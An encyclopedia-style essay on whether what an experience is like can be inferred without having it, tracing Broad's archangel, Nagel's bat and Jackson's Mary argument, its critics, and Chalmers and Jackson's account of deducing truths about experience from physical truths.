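# Whether the Character of an Experience Can Be Inferred Without Having It

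## What it means to know what an experience is like

In *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), the English philosopher C. D. Broad gave one of the clearest early versions of the question of whether anyone can work out what an experience is like without having had it. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. If chemistry were at bottom mechanics, with the same laws governing particles however they combine, the archangel could work out, without ever encountering ammonia, that nitrogen and hydrogen form it when an electric discharge passes through them, that it has three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, and that it is a gas which dissolves readily in water. He could also predict the changes in the mucous membrane and olfactory nerves of anyone who sniffed it, but not what it would smell like.

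Broad pointed out that a man who has never seen a clock can predict what one will do if he knows its construction and has learned elsewhere how springs and rigid bodies behave. The archangel can predict everything about ammonia in the same way except its smell, and this failure is not due to a lack of intelligence.

The phenomenal character of an experience is what the experience is like for the person who has it, such as the way red looks or ammonia smells. Phenomenal knowledge is knowledge of this character. Having an experience differs from knowing what it is like, since a person can have a sensation without noticing it.

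What he has is complete knowledge of the physical state of the person who sniffs, and "physical" is a wide word in this debate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* explains, it takes in physiology, the whole web of causes linking stimulus, brain and behaviour, and even the results of psychological experiments, so long as one can report them without words for how things feel. It therefore covers functional states too. A functional state is a state picked out by its role, meaning what brings it about and what it brings about in turn. Jackson, in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, counts facts about such roles as part of the physical information, because anyone clever enough could assemble them from what medical science reports. So it would be no help to tell the archangel that the smell of ammonia is whatever state ammonia causes and recoiling follows. He knew that already. (Nobody has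 a precise definition of "physical" that all sides accept, and some of the later arguments turn on the looseness.)

His method is a priori deduction, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* describes as deduction by reason alone, without empirical investigation. The premises may have come from laboratories, but once he has them, he may not look at or smell anything to reach his conclusion.

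The archangel's failure to deduce the smell does not by itself refute physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts there are, or at least fix all the others, including facts about minds. Fixing a fact is different from making it deducible, and Broad himself distinguished the two. He had no doubt that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, in the sense that the same elements in the same arrangement always yield the same stuff. He thought it was a separate question whether anyone could have deduced those properties beforehand. So far as anyone then knew, he held, one had to examine a sample. A smell might likewise depend on physical structure without exception and still be impossible for the archangel to deduce. Concluding from his failure that physicalism is false requires a further premise, and a large part of the later debate is about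 that premise.

Broad allowed that chemistry could be entirely mechanical, so his case does not rest on silver chloride. A law about purely physical properties, he granted, may seem undeducible only because we know too little about microscopic structure or our mathematics is too weak. He argued that colours and smells differ because of the concepts needed to think about them. Anyone who grasps the general idea of motion can describe a motion nobody has witnessed by giving its direction and speed. But someone who had never seen blue could not form the concept of blue from the general idea of colour. They therefore could not predict that a particular vibration would go with blue, even if they knew that vibrations of that sort always go with some colour.

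This is a version of what we can call the experience requirement, the claim that one can know what an experience is like only by having had it or one of its kind. It is stronger than the claim about the archangel's deductions, and it raises a problem for Broad's statement that the archangel could not know of the smell unless he had smelled it or "someone told him so". Someone could tell him that ammonia has a smell and that people dislike it, but if the requirement holds, nobody could tell him how it smells.

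### A Martian and a bat

Herbert Feigl, a philosopher of science, gave an example that, unlike Broad's, can't be mistaken for a failure of prediction. It appears in his essay for *Concepts, Theories, and the Mind-Body Problem* (1958), a volume he edited with Scriven and Maxwell. He borrowed from the physicist Arthur Eddington a Martian who has no sentiments of compassion or piety and who observes humans commemorating an armistice. Feigl granted the Martian complete power to predict and explain human behaviour, so he knows when the crowd will fall silent, who will weep, and every word the mourners will say about their grief. He still has none of the imagery or fellow feeling that depends on having had such sentiments oneself.

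So predicting a state and everything it makes people do and say seems to be different from knowing what the state is like. No behavioural test would reveal that the Martian lacks this knowledge, since he could always give the answer a human would give.

Feigl did not think this threatened science or physicalism. Someone blind and deaf from birth could in principle build and confirm the whole of natural science, including the psychology of vision. The sighted would mostly just be faster, because they can guess well about other people by projecting from their own case. He also thought that what one person knows by having an experience may be the same thing that another knows by description. On his account, apart from the experiences themselves, the blind person lacks only the ability to label colours correctly if he ever saw them. This seems to leave something out, since people usually suppose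 that someone can label red on sight because she knows what red is like. If so, the ability to label is a product of the knowledge and can't be the whole of it.

Feigl conceded that a psychiatrist who has never come close to mania can get an idea of it by extrapolating from her own milder spells of elation. The experience requirement therefore has to include the words "or one of its kind". Those words are vague, because it is unclear how much mild elation can differ from mania, or one blue from another, before the extrapolation fails.

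Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) describes a case where imagining another creature's experience fails badly. Most bats find their way by sonar, giving out high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes. Humans have no comparable sense, and there is no reason to suppose that sonar feels like anything a human can experience or imagine. A person can picture having webbed arms, poor eyesight and a habit of hanging upside down in an attic, but they would be imagining only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. B. A. Farrell had used a similar example in 1950, with humans trying to grasp a Martian's senses, and had concluded that physicalism was in no danger.

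Nagel uses the bat to introduce the idea of a point of view. On his account, people often know quite well what another person's experience is like, because they are similar enough to take up that person's point of view, so experiences are not private to individuals. The less similar the two are, the harder this becomes. Learning physical facts doesn't depend on such similarity. Human scientists can learn bat neurophysiology with no special difficulty, and a clever Martian might come to know more about the human brain than any human does.

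He then argued that the usual pattern of scientific explanation is hard to apply to experience. A Martian without sight can understand lightning perfectly well as an electrical discharge, because physics describes lightning without reference to how it looks to people. How an experience appears to its subject can't be set aside in this way, because that is what needs explaining, and a description that leaves out the subject's point of view seems to move away from it.

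Nagel held that nobody can yet understand physicalism, because nobody has any idea how it could be true. Readers often take him to have argued that it is false, but he said that this conclusion would be a mistake. He compared physicalism to the claim that matter is energy, made by a philosopher before Socrates. The philosopher would have been right without having any idea why. A person can even have evidence for a claim without understanding how it could be true. Someone who has never heard of metamorphosis, for example, might lock a caterpillar in a sterile safe and find a butterfly there weeks later. He would have good reason to think that the butterfly is, or once was, the caterpillar, but no idea how that could be.

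Nagel allowed that humans might know something of the bat's experience. In a note he remarked that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking the tongue or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's finer sonar. He thought that partial access to the bat's point of view gives a partial conception of its experience, but that no conception is possible without any access.

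### What one might want to infer

"Can we know what it is like?" combines several questions. One might want to infer only that a creature's state is an experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be in it. Broad denied that his archangel could infer even this, since he could not predict "a smell in general". Nagel assumed that bats, being mammals, have experiences, and he inferred from their structure and behaviour that they feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Nagel already knew that he himself had experiences and reasoned by likeness, while the archangel knows only mechanics.

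Knowing what an experience is like can also mean knowing how it resembles and differs from others. Orange is closer to red than to green, and colours can be ordered by hue, brightness and saturation. Someone who has never seen a colour can learn that order. Nagel hoped for a broader method of this kind, which he called an objective phenomenology, that would describe experiences, at least in part, to beings who cannot have them. He expected it to work best for the structural features of perception. He dismissed comparisons across the senses, such as the old remark that red is like the sound of a trumpet.

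The remaining part is what the experience is like in itself, such as how red looks, as opposed to where it sits among the other colours. Nagel warned that the English phrase "what it is like" is misleading because it sounds like a request for a comparison, when he meant how the experience is for the subject. He thought that anyone explaining sight to a person blind from birth would "reach a blank wall eventually", however good the structural description became. Most writers share that expectation, but it can be disputed. If the resemblances were rich enough, perhaps only one quality could occupy each place in the order, and the structural description would then tell us more about that quality than it seems to.

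### Four routes to an answer

In Frank Jackson's famous thought experiment, Mary is a scientist in a black-and-white room who knows all about colour vision but has never seen a colour. There are four ways she might try to find out how red looks.

Someone who has never seen red might deduce how a tomato looks to another person from a full description of the light and of that person's eye and brain. Broad thought this impossible. Jackson once agreed but now holds that the deduction is possible in principle, according to Gertler (2005), in *The Knowledge Argument*.

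A person who has never seen red might use a drug or an electrode to put her brain in the state other people's brains are in when they look at a tomato, with no red object present. If this works by giving her an experience of red, her case is consistent with the claim that knowing what an experience is like requires having it. A harder case for that claim is one in which she rearranges her brain to be as it would be if she had seen red, without ever having the experience.

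A scientist who has never had an experience might try to simulate it. Simulating a state means computing a model of it, while instantiating a state means being in it. A program that calculates how the visual cortex responds to red light is a simulation, and philosophers disagree about whether running one could ever amount to seeing red. The scientist's own imagination falls awkwardly between the two. Nagel held that to imagine another's experience "sympathetically" is to put oneself into a conscious state that resembles it, which goes a little way towards instantiating it. A person who has never seen a colour may have no such state to call up.

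Or she might match physical signals to reports. She records the brains of many people while they look at coloured cards and say what they see, finds the pattern that accompanies the answer "red", and can then tell from a recording alone that a stranger is seeing red. Feigl imagined an instrument, the autocerebroscope, that would let people do this with their own brains. Her predictions could become arbitrarily accurate, but they would depend on how other people use the word "red". Whether she knew how red looks would be a separate question, as it was for the Martian.

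Sometimes the routes have to be combined. Gertler points out that the scientist might take a hallucinogen in her colourless room and have an experience of red. She would then be acquainted with the look of red, but unable to say whether people see it when they look at tomatoes or when they look at grass. She could find out from a scan of her brain during the episode.

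## The knowledge argument and its premises

In 1982 Frank Jackson, a self-described "qualia freak", wanted an argument against physicalism that would persuade people who did not already agree with him. Qualia are the features that make up what an experience is like, such as the hurtfulness of a pain. Jackson thought people who believed in qualia already had a perfectly good argument: no physical description captures the smell of a rose, so physicalism is false. But many philosophers did not find its premise obvious. He had a similar complaint about the argument that there could be creatures physically identical to us but without experiences, because some people sincerely deny that such creatures are possible. He therefore looked for premises that almost everyone would grant.

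### Fred and Mary

Jackson began with an imaginary man, Fred, who has better colour vision than anyone on record. Fred sorts a batch of ripe tomatoes into two roughly equal groups, and if someone blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes and asks him to sort them again, he makes the same two groups. He explains that the tomatoes come in two colours, which he calls red1 and red2. To him, these differ as much as yellow and blue do, and physiologists find that his visual system separates two groups of wavelengths in the red part of the spectrum just as sharply.

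Jackson thought we should admit that Fred sees at least one colour that the rest of us do not. Refusing would repeat the mistake of the blind community in H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind", who treat a sighted visitor's extra sense as merely a capacity to avoid ditches and win fights. We might discover that Fred has an extra kind of cone in his eye and trace its effects all the way to his sorting of the tomatoes, and we still would not know what the extra colour is like. Jackson added that if surgeons could transplant Fred's visual system into someone else, people would be enormously interested, because they would expect to find out at last what Fred had been trying to tell them. They could hardly expect that if they already knew everything about him.

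Jackson makes the same point with an ordinary person, Mary, and a familiar colour. She has learned from black-and-white television how light from the sky acts on the retina and how this leads someone's lungs and vocal cords to produce the words "The sky is blue". Jackson thought this could be taught in black and white, since otherwise the Open University would have to use colour television. Then someone lets Mary out of her black-and-white room, or gives her a colour television. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something about the world and about people's visual experience of it. He concluded that her earlier knowledge was incomplete, although she had all the physical information, and that physicalism is therefore false.

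Earlier examples had nothing like Mary's release from her room. A physicalist can simply insist that Broad's archangel would know the smell of ammonia, and the discussion ends there. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who insists that Mary already knows what red is like inside her room has to explain why she seems to learn something when she leaves.

Some readers have worried that a colourless room would not keep Mary from having colour experiences. When Jackson retold the story in *Mind and Illusion*, he had her painted white all over and dressed in black. One could also suppose that she sees only in black and white from birth until doctors change her visual system. The argument does not depend much on these details.

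Jackson thought his argument differed from Nagel's argument about the bat in two ways. First, his complaint was that Fred's experience has a property of which we are ignorant, not that we do not know what it is like to be Fred. Physicalists can accept that only Fred can know that he himself is the one seeing the colour. Second, Jackson thought that Nagel's difficulty of extrapolating from human experiences to a bat's does no damage to physicalism, because physicalists make no special claims about human powers of imagination. If physicalism were true, we would already have the information and would not need to extrapolate. Gertler notes that some readers find the first contrast a quirk of exposition, because Nagel's argument works just as well for the general property of what it is like to use echolocation.

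### The clarifications of 1986

Four years later, in *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), Jackson answered objections that Paul Churchland had made in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985). He first set out what the argument does not assume.

Jackson claimed only that Mary, as things stand, would not know what it is like to sense red. His argument does not assume that she cannot imagine it, and he called it a dubious claim that nobody could imagine sensing red without having sensed it. The knowledge argument therefore does not need the strict form of the experience requirement, though people often treat the two as one.

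Jackson also denies that Mary has merely failed to draw a conclusion. A person can know that *a* is *F* and that *a* is the same thing as *b*, yet not realise that *b* is *F* because she has not put the two together. If Mary's ignorance were of that kind, it would not threaten physicalism. But Jackson finds it very hard to believe that more logic would help her. He holds that, on her release, she will not say she could have worked it all out beforehand.

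His other clarification concerns whose experiences Mary learns about. Before her release there were no facts about her own experience of red, so she could not have known any. A physicalist can agree that she learns some once she has the experience, because her brain has changed. The argument depends on what she discovers about the people she had been studying. Their experiences had all along had a feature that was obvious to them but hidden from her, even though she knew every physical fact about them.

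### A weak and a strong reading

Terence Horgan noticed in 1984 that Jackson's phrase "physical information" is ambiguous. It can mean information that belongs to a physical theory or follows from one. It can also mean information about physical things and physical properties, whatever words or concepts one uses to express it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this distinction to separate two arguments. The weak one concerns what kinds of knowledge there are:

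1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
2. Before her release, she lacks some knowledge about human colour vision.
3. Therefore, some knowledge about human colour vision is not physical knowledge.

The strong one concerns what facts there are:

1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about human colour vision.
2. Before her release, there is some fact about human colour vision that she does not know.
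3. Therefore, some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

Jackson meant the strong argument, which is the only one that threatens physicalism. A physicalist can accept more than one way of knowing about colour vision, as long as everything known is physical.

Many philosophers would say that someone can lack knowledge without being ignorant of any fact. For example, John might be in Amsterdam but believe that he is in Venice. If he has also forgotten that he is John, he may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises where he is, he gains, on this view, new knowledge of a fact he already knew in another way. Mary might be in the same position. Perhaps the fact that people's experiences of tomatoes have a certain character just is a fact about their brains, which she knew under a neurological description and now knows under a phenomenal concept, one that picks out an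 experience by how it feels.

Jackson says that Mary could not have worked out what seeing red is like, but it doesn't follow that she learns a further fact when she sees it. John could memorise the location of every person on Earth, draw every logical consequence, and still not learn which of them he is. So, at least in cases like his, a person can gain knowledge they couldn't have deduced from what they already knew, without learning a further fact. Much of the debate since then has been about whether Mary's case is like John's.

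Jackson argued that physicalists cannot escape the argument this way. If complete physical knowledge is not complete knowledge of our world, he reasoned, then our world must differ from a physically identical world where complete physical knowledge *is* complete knowledge. Since the two worlds are physically identical, they must differ in non-physical facts. This assumes that such a second world is possible. A physicalist who thinks that the physical facts guarantee the experiences will reply that any world physically identical to ours contains people who see red, and that a scientist shut in a black-and-white room there would be missing exactly what Mary is missing.

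Part of the disagreement is verbal. John learns a new fact if we count facts finely, but not if we count them coarsely. As Gertler observes, someone who counts finely should reject the premise that physicalism requires all facts to be physical facts, while someone who counts coarsely should reject the premise that Mary's learning shows she was missing a fact. The substantive disagreement is over whether the two ways of thinking about an experience correspond to two properties of it.

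### Marianna and the colour of the sky

Martine Nida-Rümelin argued that Mary makes two advances at once when she leaves the room, and she invented a case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which one happens before the other. Like Mary, Marianna grows up in a black-and-white environment. She then spends time among abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, but sees no yellow bananas or pictures of landscapes. Someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, and she wonders which has the colour other people see when they look at a cloudless sky. She might well guess the red one. Eventually she goes outside, sees the sky and learns which it is.

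When Marianna first sees colours, she gains phenomenal concepts. With these she can ask a question she could not have asked before, and she can get the answer wrong. In one sense, she has learned what it is like to see blue, without learning that this is how the sky looks to people. In another sense, she may have believed all her life that the sky looks blue to them, because her friends told her so, but she could not connect what they said with any of the colours on the slides.

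Jackson's argument concerns other people's experiences, so Nida-Rümelin took the knowledge in question to be what Marianna gains when she sees the sky. She thought "knowing what it is like" described this knowledge poorly. Robert Stalnaker replied that the puzzling achievement came earlier, indoors, when Marianna first saw colours. This seems right if the question is what someone can infer. If Marianna had Mary's scientific knowledge, she could work out which slide was blue without going outside, by scanning her own brain, like the scientist who takes a hallucinogen in her colourless room. Before she has seen any colours, she seems to have no comparable method, because she has no colour experiences of her own to scan.

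### Whether Mary knows every physical fact

In the story, Mary learns everything that books and lectures can convey. The strong argument requires that this include every physical fact, but a few philosophers have objected that some physical facts cannot be conveyed this way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Harman argued in 1990 that some functional facts about colour vision escape Mary, since she has no concept of an object's being red. The obvious reply is that she can identify red objects by the light they reflect. If Harman's concept involves more than that, we need to know what else it involves and why Mary could not learn it from lectures. This looks like the original puzzle again, applied to red objects instead of experiences of red.

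In 1992, Owen Flanagan distinguished metaphysical physicalism, the view that there are no non-physical things, properties or facts, from linguistic physicalism, the view that the languages of the physical sciences can express everything physical. He thought that Mary's case might refute the linguistic doctrine but leaves the metaphysical one intact. Jackson had committed physicalists to something close to the linguistic doctrine in a 1986 note, where he wrote that if physicalism is true, then anyone who knows everything expressible in explicitly physical language knows everything. Torin Alter, who later defended the knowledge argument in a book, made a related point in 1998. The argument needs the premise that people can learn every physical fact discursively, that is, from statements, and Alter thought that nobody had established this premise.

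These replies make it unclear what "physical" means. If a physical fact need not be one that physical science can state, why call it physical? A dualist could agree with Flanagan that there are facts about experience that no science can express, and it is not obvious what they would still disagree about.

In 2023 Alex Moran distinguished narrowly physical facts, which fundamental physics reveals, from broadly physical facts, which hold wholly in virtue of the narrowly physical ones. He proposes that facts about what it is like to see red are broadly physical, but that Mary can come to know them only by leaving the room. This restores a meaning to the word "physical", but it assumes that whatever holds wholly in virtue of physical facts is itself physical, which some philosophers dispute.

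Defenders of the argument can also use "physical" narrowly, for truths about microphysics and perhaps chemistry, as David Chalmers suggested in a reply set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It's much harder to deny that Mary could learn those truths from lectures. But truths of biology then count as non-physical too, so the existence of some non-physical truth no longer refutes physicalism. Defenders must now show that the narrowly physical truths do not guarantee the truths about experience. Mary's ignorance shows this only if whatever the physical truths guarantee can also be deduced from them.

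Another old difficulty is which physics Mary is supposed to learn. Present-day physics is surely incomplete, and nobody knows what an ideal physics would contain, so it is hard to judge whether she could learn it in black and white. One answer is that ideal physics, like today's, will deal entirely with structure and change, which lectures can convey. But then perhaps matter also has an intrinsic nature that physics does not describe and Mary's lectures leave out. The knowledge argument does not seem to refute a physicalist who holds this. However, someone who explains experience by this hidden nature may be closer to Jackson's view in 1982 than to the view of most physicalists.

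### Whether Mary learns anything

Jackson wrote that Mary "will not say 'ho, hum'" when she first sees colour. In *Who knows what Mary knew?*, Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) presented a version of the story to members of the general US population to find out how many share his intuition that Mary doesn't know what seeing red is like until she sees it. They found that 82.1% of respondents shared it, significantly more than chance would produce, and the result held across demographic groups.

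This is useful evidence that people do not acquire the intuition by studying philosophy. It also suits Jackson's purpose, since he wanted premises that appeal to as many people as possible. But it does not show that the intuition is true, and a better-than-chance result rules out little more than random answers. The respondents also judged only whether Mary knows what red is like, and the majority's answer is compatible with both readings of the argument. Someone who thinks that Mary gains only an ability, or a new way of thinking about an old fact, would give the same answer. The majority's agreement therefore does little to support the strong argument's premise that there is a fact she does not know.

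Perhaps nobody is in a position to judge whether Mary could deduce what red is like, since she knows everything physical about colour vision and neither the respondents nor the philosophers do. Daniel Stoljar has argued that we may be ignorant of physical facts that would allow her to deduce it. Gertler gives the usual response that we need to understand only what sort of facts Mary knows, not every one of them. That is reasonable if future science will contain more facts of the same sort, but Stoljar doubts that it will.

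Tom McClelland has turned the point into a dilemma. If defenders of the argument have no reason to think that a completed science would leave out what red is like, we should not accept what they say about Mary. If they do have such a reason, it defeats physicalism by itself and they do not need her story. The second possibility is compatible with Jackson's later description of the story, in *Mind and Illusion*, as a way to make "vivid and appealing" a claim about what we cannot deduce. The story can still help people see why they should accept a premise, even if it is redundant as a proof.

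Some philosophers think the majority is wrong. Daniel Dennett imagines that someone tries to trick Mary on her release by showing her a blue banana. He argues that she would know at once that the banana was the wrong colour. She might, for instance, examine her own brain and find the activity that goes with seeing blue. But she would be looking at the banana while she did this, so even if nobody could fool her about which colour she was seeing, she might still be learning what blue looks like.

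Churchland makes the bolder suggestion that Mary could imagine the experience in advance. Suppose she has learned to introspect in the language of neuroscience, and notices a certain frequency of firing in a certain layer of her visual cortex instead of a sensation of grey. If she knows what firing pattern a tomato would cause, perhaps she can imagine being in that state. Similarly, a trained musician who is told the name of an unusual chord he has never heard can, given time, construct it in his head and then pick it out from several chords. Most people at first hear a chord as an undivided whole, and learn to hear the notes in it through training. Churchland thinks that colour sensations may also have parts. In Edwin Land's theory of colour vision, three values, one for each type of cone in the eye, determine every colour.

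The musician, however, has already heard the notes. On Land's theory, the greys in Mary's room would also be combinations of three values, but the three would always be about equal, so she has never encountered them separately or in unequal proportions. No one can settle by reflection alone whether she could imagine red from that experience, and Churchland is right that Jackson cannot just assume she couldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more general objection. People usually assume that one can learn physics whatever senses one has. Even if Mary's experience of greys would help her imagine red, it's hard to see how someone with no visual experience could do it from the same physical knowledge.

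Jackson answered that it does not matter what Mary could imagine, since she still would not know. This reply is fair against a critic who agrees that she would not know, but less effective against Churchland, who thinks complete neuroscience would give Mary detailed information about what sensations are like.

### Whether the argument refutes dualism too

Churchland also objected to the argument's logic, claiming that "knows about" changes meaning between the premises. He took Jackson to reason that Mary knows everything about brain states but not everything about sensations, so sensations are not brain states. According to Churchland, Mary knows about brain states by having mastered a large set of sentences, while the knowledge she lacks may consist in having a representation of redness in some medium that the brain uses before language. She might then have one kind of knowledge about something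 and lack the other kind about the same thing.

Jackson replied that this was not his argument. His premises were that Mary knows everything *physical* about other people and that she does not know everything about them. He did not claim that she knows everything about brain states, since he thought she is ignorant of the qualia that go with them. His wording avoids the fallacy, but it does not by itself show that what she lacks is knowledge of a fact.

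Churchland supported his objection with a parody. In it, dualism is true, the mind consists of a non-material substance called ectoplasm, and Mary is the world's leading ectoplasmologist. She learns every law of ectoplasm from her black-and-white television but still does not know what it is like to see red. By Jackson's reasoning, dualism is therefore false as well.

Jackson thought that Mary could learn the whole story according to physicalism in her black-and-white room, but not the whole story according to dualism. Lectures could plausibly teach her everything physicalists believe in, because nobody needs colour television to learn physics. They could also tell her some things about qualia, for instance that the one we call "yellow" differs from the one we call "blue" almost as much as white differs from black. But there is no reason to suppose that black-and-white lectures could tell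 her everything about qualia.

Gertler remarks that this may seem question-begging, although many philosophers find it highly intuitive. It also allows only the dualist to say that lectures cannot teach some facts in her theory, and the physicalist might want to say the same. If Flanagan or Moran is right, the physicalist can, and the argument favors neither theory. It would then count against any theory, whether about neurons or ectoplasm, whose supporters claim that they can state all of it in a lecture.

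Several philosophers have concluded that the argument's real target is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls objectivism. This is the view that an objective description of what exists can be complete, and that no part of reality requires a particular type of experience to understand it. In Robert Howell's version, Mary had all the objective information before she left the room but understood more about the world afterwards, so objective information is not enough for a complete understanding of it. Someone can accept this conclusion and still hold that the microphysical facts necessitate all the others.

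It is unclear whether that is still physicalism, both because of the same worry about the word "physical" and because some opponents of physicalism, such as emergentists, could also accept that microphysics necessitates everything else. Sam Coleman tries to solve the first problem by returning to Fred. A property can be objective in the sense that anyone with good enough senses and intelligence could understand it, or in the sense that one could understand it without having any particular experience. Fred's extra colour seems to be objective only in the first way, since anyone given his visual system could come to know it, but only by seeing it. Coleman argues that physicalists need only the first sort of objectivity. If he is right, a physicalist can accept that nobody could work out what Fred's colour is like from a description.

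### Jackson's change of mind

Jackson now rejects the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the change to a 1995 postscript, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places it in the late 1990s. One of his two main reasons goes back to a view he defended in 1982 along with the Mary thought experiment.

In that paper Jackson held that qualia are epiphenomenal, meaning here that brain processes cause them but they have no effects on anything physical. He suggested that one brain process might produce both the hurtfulness of a pain and the cry that follows, even though the hurtfulness seems to cause the cry. He compared this to a Western in which John Wayne's head jerks back after Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen. The projector produces both images, and the image of the fist does not move the image of the head. He also thought qualia could have evolved without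 being useful themselves, as by-products of useful brain processes, just as a polar bear's coat keeps it warm but is also heavy and slows it down.

If qualia are epiphenomenal, it is hard to see how anyone could know about them. When Mary leaves the room and says "so that's what red is like", the quale plays no part in causing her words or the brain events that lead to them. Jackson later concluded that such knowledge would be impossible, so something had to be wrong with the knowledge argument. This is a good reason to doubt epiphenomenalism, but a weaker one for giving up the argument. One can accept the argument and hold that qualia do affect the brain, though this means denying that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Jackson's version of epiphenomenalism also allowed qualia to affect other mental states, which might include Mary's knowledge, although it would still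 be odd if they had no effect on what she says about them.

His other reason was that he had come to think the argument depends on a mistaken picture of sensory experience. He adopted representationalism, the view that the phenomenal character of an experience consists entirely in how it represents things as being. Gertler gives the example of Joe, one of Mary's subjects, looking at a tomato. Representationalists hold that a content like "there is something round and red before me" fully captures the visual quality of Joe's experience, although a realistic content would be far more detailed. Mary can in principle know what Joe's states represent without leaving her room, so on this view she can know what it is like for him to see red, even if the deduction is beyond any actual human.

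Jackson kept his belief that physicalism requires such a deduction to be possible, but he gave up the claim that Mary learns a new truth. He now thinks that she gains only abilities. She may want to say that she has learned that seeing red is like *this*, but on his view "this" has nothing suitable to refer to. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he still took seriously the possibility that we learn from the physical sciences mostly about causes and relations and little about the intrinsic nature of the world, but he no longer thought this gave any reason to believe that Mary learns something new about how things are.

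Representationalism may not solve the problem so easily. In her room, Mary can think that something round and red is in front of Joe. Her thought then has much the same content as his experience, but it does not give her an experience of red. The representationalist therefore has to say what is distinctive about representing redness visually. Jackson accepts that there is a special phenomenal way of representing and holds that a physicalist can explain it. Alter doubts that a physicalist can, and thinks the knowledge argument could perhaps be restated in representationalist terms, with Mary knowing everything that Joe's experience represents but not what it is like to represent it visually.

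## Whether the character of an experience follows from the physical facts

Jackson still holds that if everything is physical, a perfect reasoner who knew the physical facts could deduce what other people's experiences are like. The non-deducibility claim, as Alter states it in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, is that there are truths about phenomenal character that nobody, not even a perfect reasoner, can deduce a priori from the complete physical truth. This claim does not entail the experience requirement, since there may be ways other than deduction to learn how red looks without seeing it.

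### P, T, I and Q

The phrase "the complete physical truth" is too loose for a claim about deduction, so Chalmers and Jackson (2001) broke it into parts in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*. The paper stays neutral on whether anyone could deduce the character of an experience from the physical facts. Chalmers had argued that nobody could, while Jackson had come to think that somebody could.

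P is the conjunction of all the truths of a completed microphysics, including its laws and the position, velocity and mass of every particle. Chalmers and Jackson stipulate that any mental properties that turn out to be fundamental do not count as part of physics.

P is compatible with the existence of angels, since a world could contain all our particles and some angels as well. T rules out such additions. It is the statement that our world is a minimal one in which P is true, so nothing exists beyond what P requires.

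P and T together are like a complete map without a "you are here" marker. Someone could know everything on it and still not know that she is Australian, or that life evolved in the past. I adds the marker, in the form of two truths, "I am A" and "now is B", where A is a description that fits only one person and B is one that fits only one time. John, who had memorised the location of everyone on Earth but forgotten that he was John, lacked a truth of this kind. If Mary has I among her premises and still can't deduce how red looks, her ignorance is not quite the same as his.

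Q is a truth about phenomenal character, such as the truth about what it is like for Joe to see a tomato. (Chalmers and Jackson use the letter for all such truths at once. This makes little difference, since someone who could deduce each of them could deduce the lot.) The non-deducibility claim is that, for at least some Q, nobody can know the following a priori:

If P, T and I, then Q.

This conditional is false only if P, T and I are all true and Q is false. Even a dualist can accept it, because she thinks the world contains experiences that P does not require, which would make T false. The dispute is about whether anyone could know the conditional by reasoning alone. Chalmers and Jackson set aside limits of memory and attention, as we do when we call a very long truth of arithmetic a priori, so it doesn't matter that no human could keep P in mind.

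The claim is also compatible with knowing a good deal about other minds. Chalmers and Jackson remark that P, together with what someone knows about her own mind, might be a good guide to what other people feel without implying it. If there are laws connecting brain states with experiences, someone who had inferred them from observed regularities could add them to P, T and I and deduce particular experiences. Mary's difficulty is that she doesn't have such laws.

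Apart from the Mary argument, the usual reason for believing that the character of an experience doesn't follow a priori from the physical facts is that we seem able to conceive of the same physical facts with different experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an inverted twin, who is physically identical to someone but whose experience of a ripe tomato is like that person's experience of a ripe zucchini. A zombie is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. If facts about experience followed a priori from the physical facts, the descriptions of these creatures would contain a hidden contradiction. Nobody has found one, but that doesn't prove there is none.

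### The boiling point of water

Chalmers and Jackson think that facts about water are different from facts about the character of experience. Joseph Levine also uses the boiling of water as his standard example in his writings on what he called the explanatory gap between brain and experience. According to Seeger's *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument*, the earlier version of Levine's argument treats the explanation of boiling as a deduction.

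The deduction begins with the forces between H2O molecules. As H2O warms up, more of its molecules move fast enough to escape the others, and the pressure of the vapour rises. When the molecules reach a certain average energy, which we label 100 degrees, this pressure equals that of the air at sea level, and bubbles of vapour can grow inside the liquid. If we defined 100 degrees as the temperature at which water boils, the result would be trivial, so it is better to think of the energy. All of this follows from P, at least for someone with unlimited powers of calculation.

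The conclusion so far is about H2O, and the reasoner still has to reach one about water. Since Saul Kripke's work, most philosophers have held that water is necessarily H2O but that nobody could know this a priori. In 1995 Jackson explained how the deduction is still possible. He agreed that nobody can deduce that water covers most of the planet from "H2O covers most of the planet" alone. But anyone who understands the word "water" can deduce this without further observation if they are also told that H2O fills the lakes and oceans, looks clear, has little taste, and is what people call "water". People had to discover these facts about H2O, but a complete physical account would include most of them.

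P alone does not obviously imply all the ordinary truths about water, because looking clear and having little taste are partly matters of how water seems to us. Chalmers and Jackson therefore add Q to the premises and argue only that P, Q, T and I together imply those truths. They imagine a person with a machine that stores P, does the calculations, and uses virtual reality to give her the experiences that Q describes. She could point it at any part of the world and find out whether there was water there. The machine has to supply the experiences because, if the non-deducibility claim is true, they cannot be calculated from P. The same gap therefore reappears wherever our concept of something depends on how it looks or feels.

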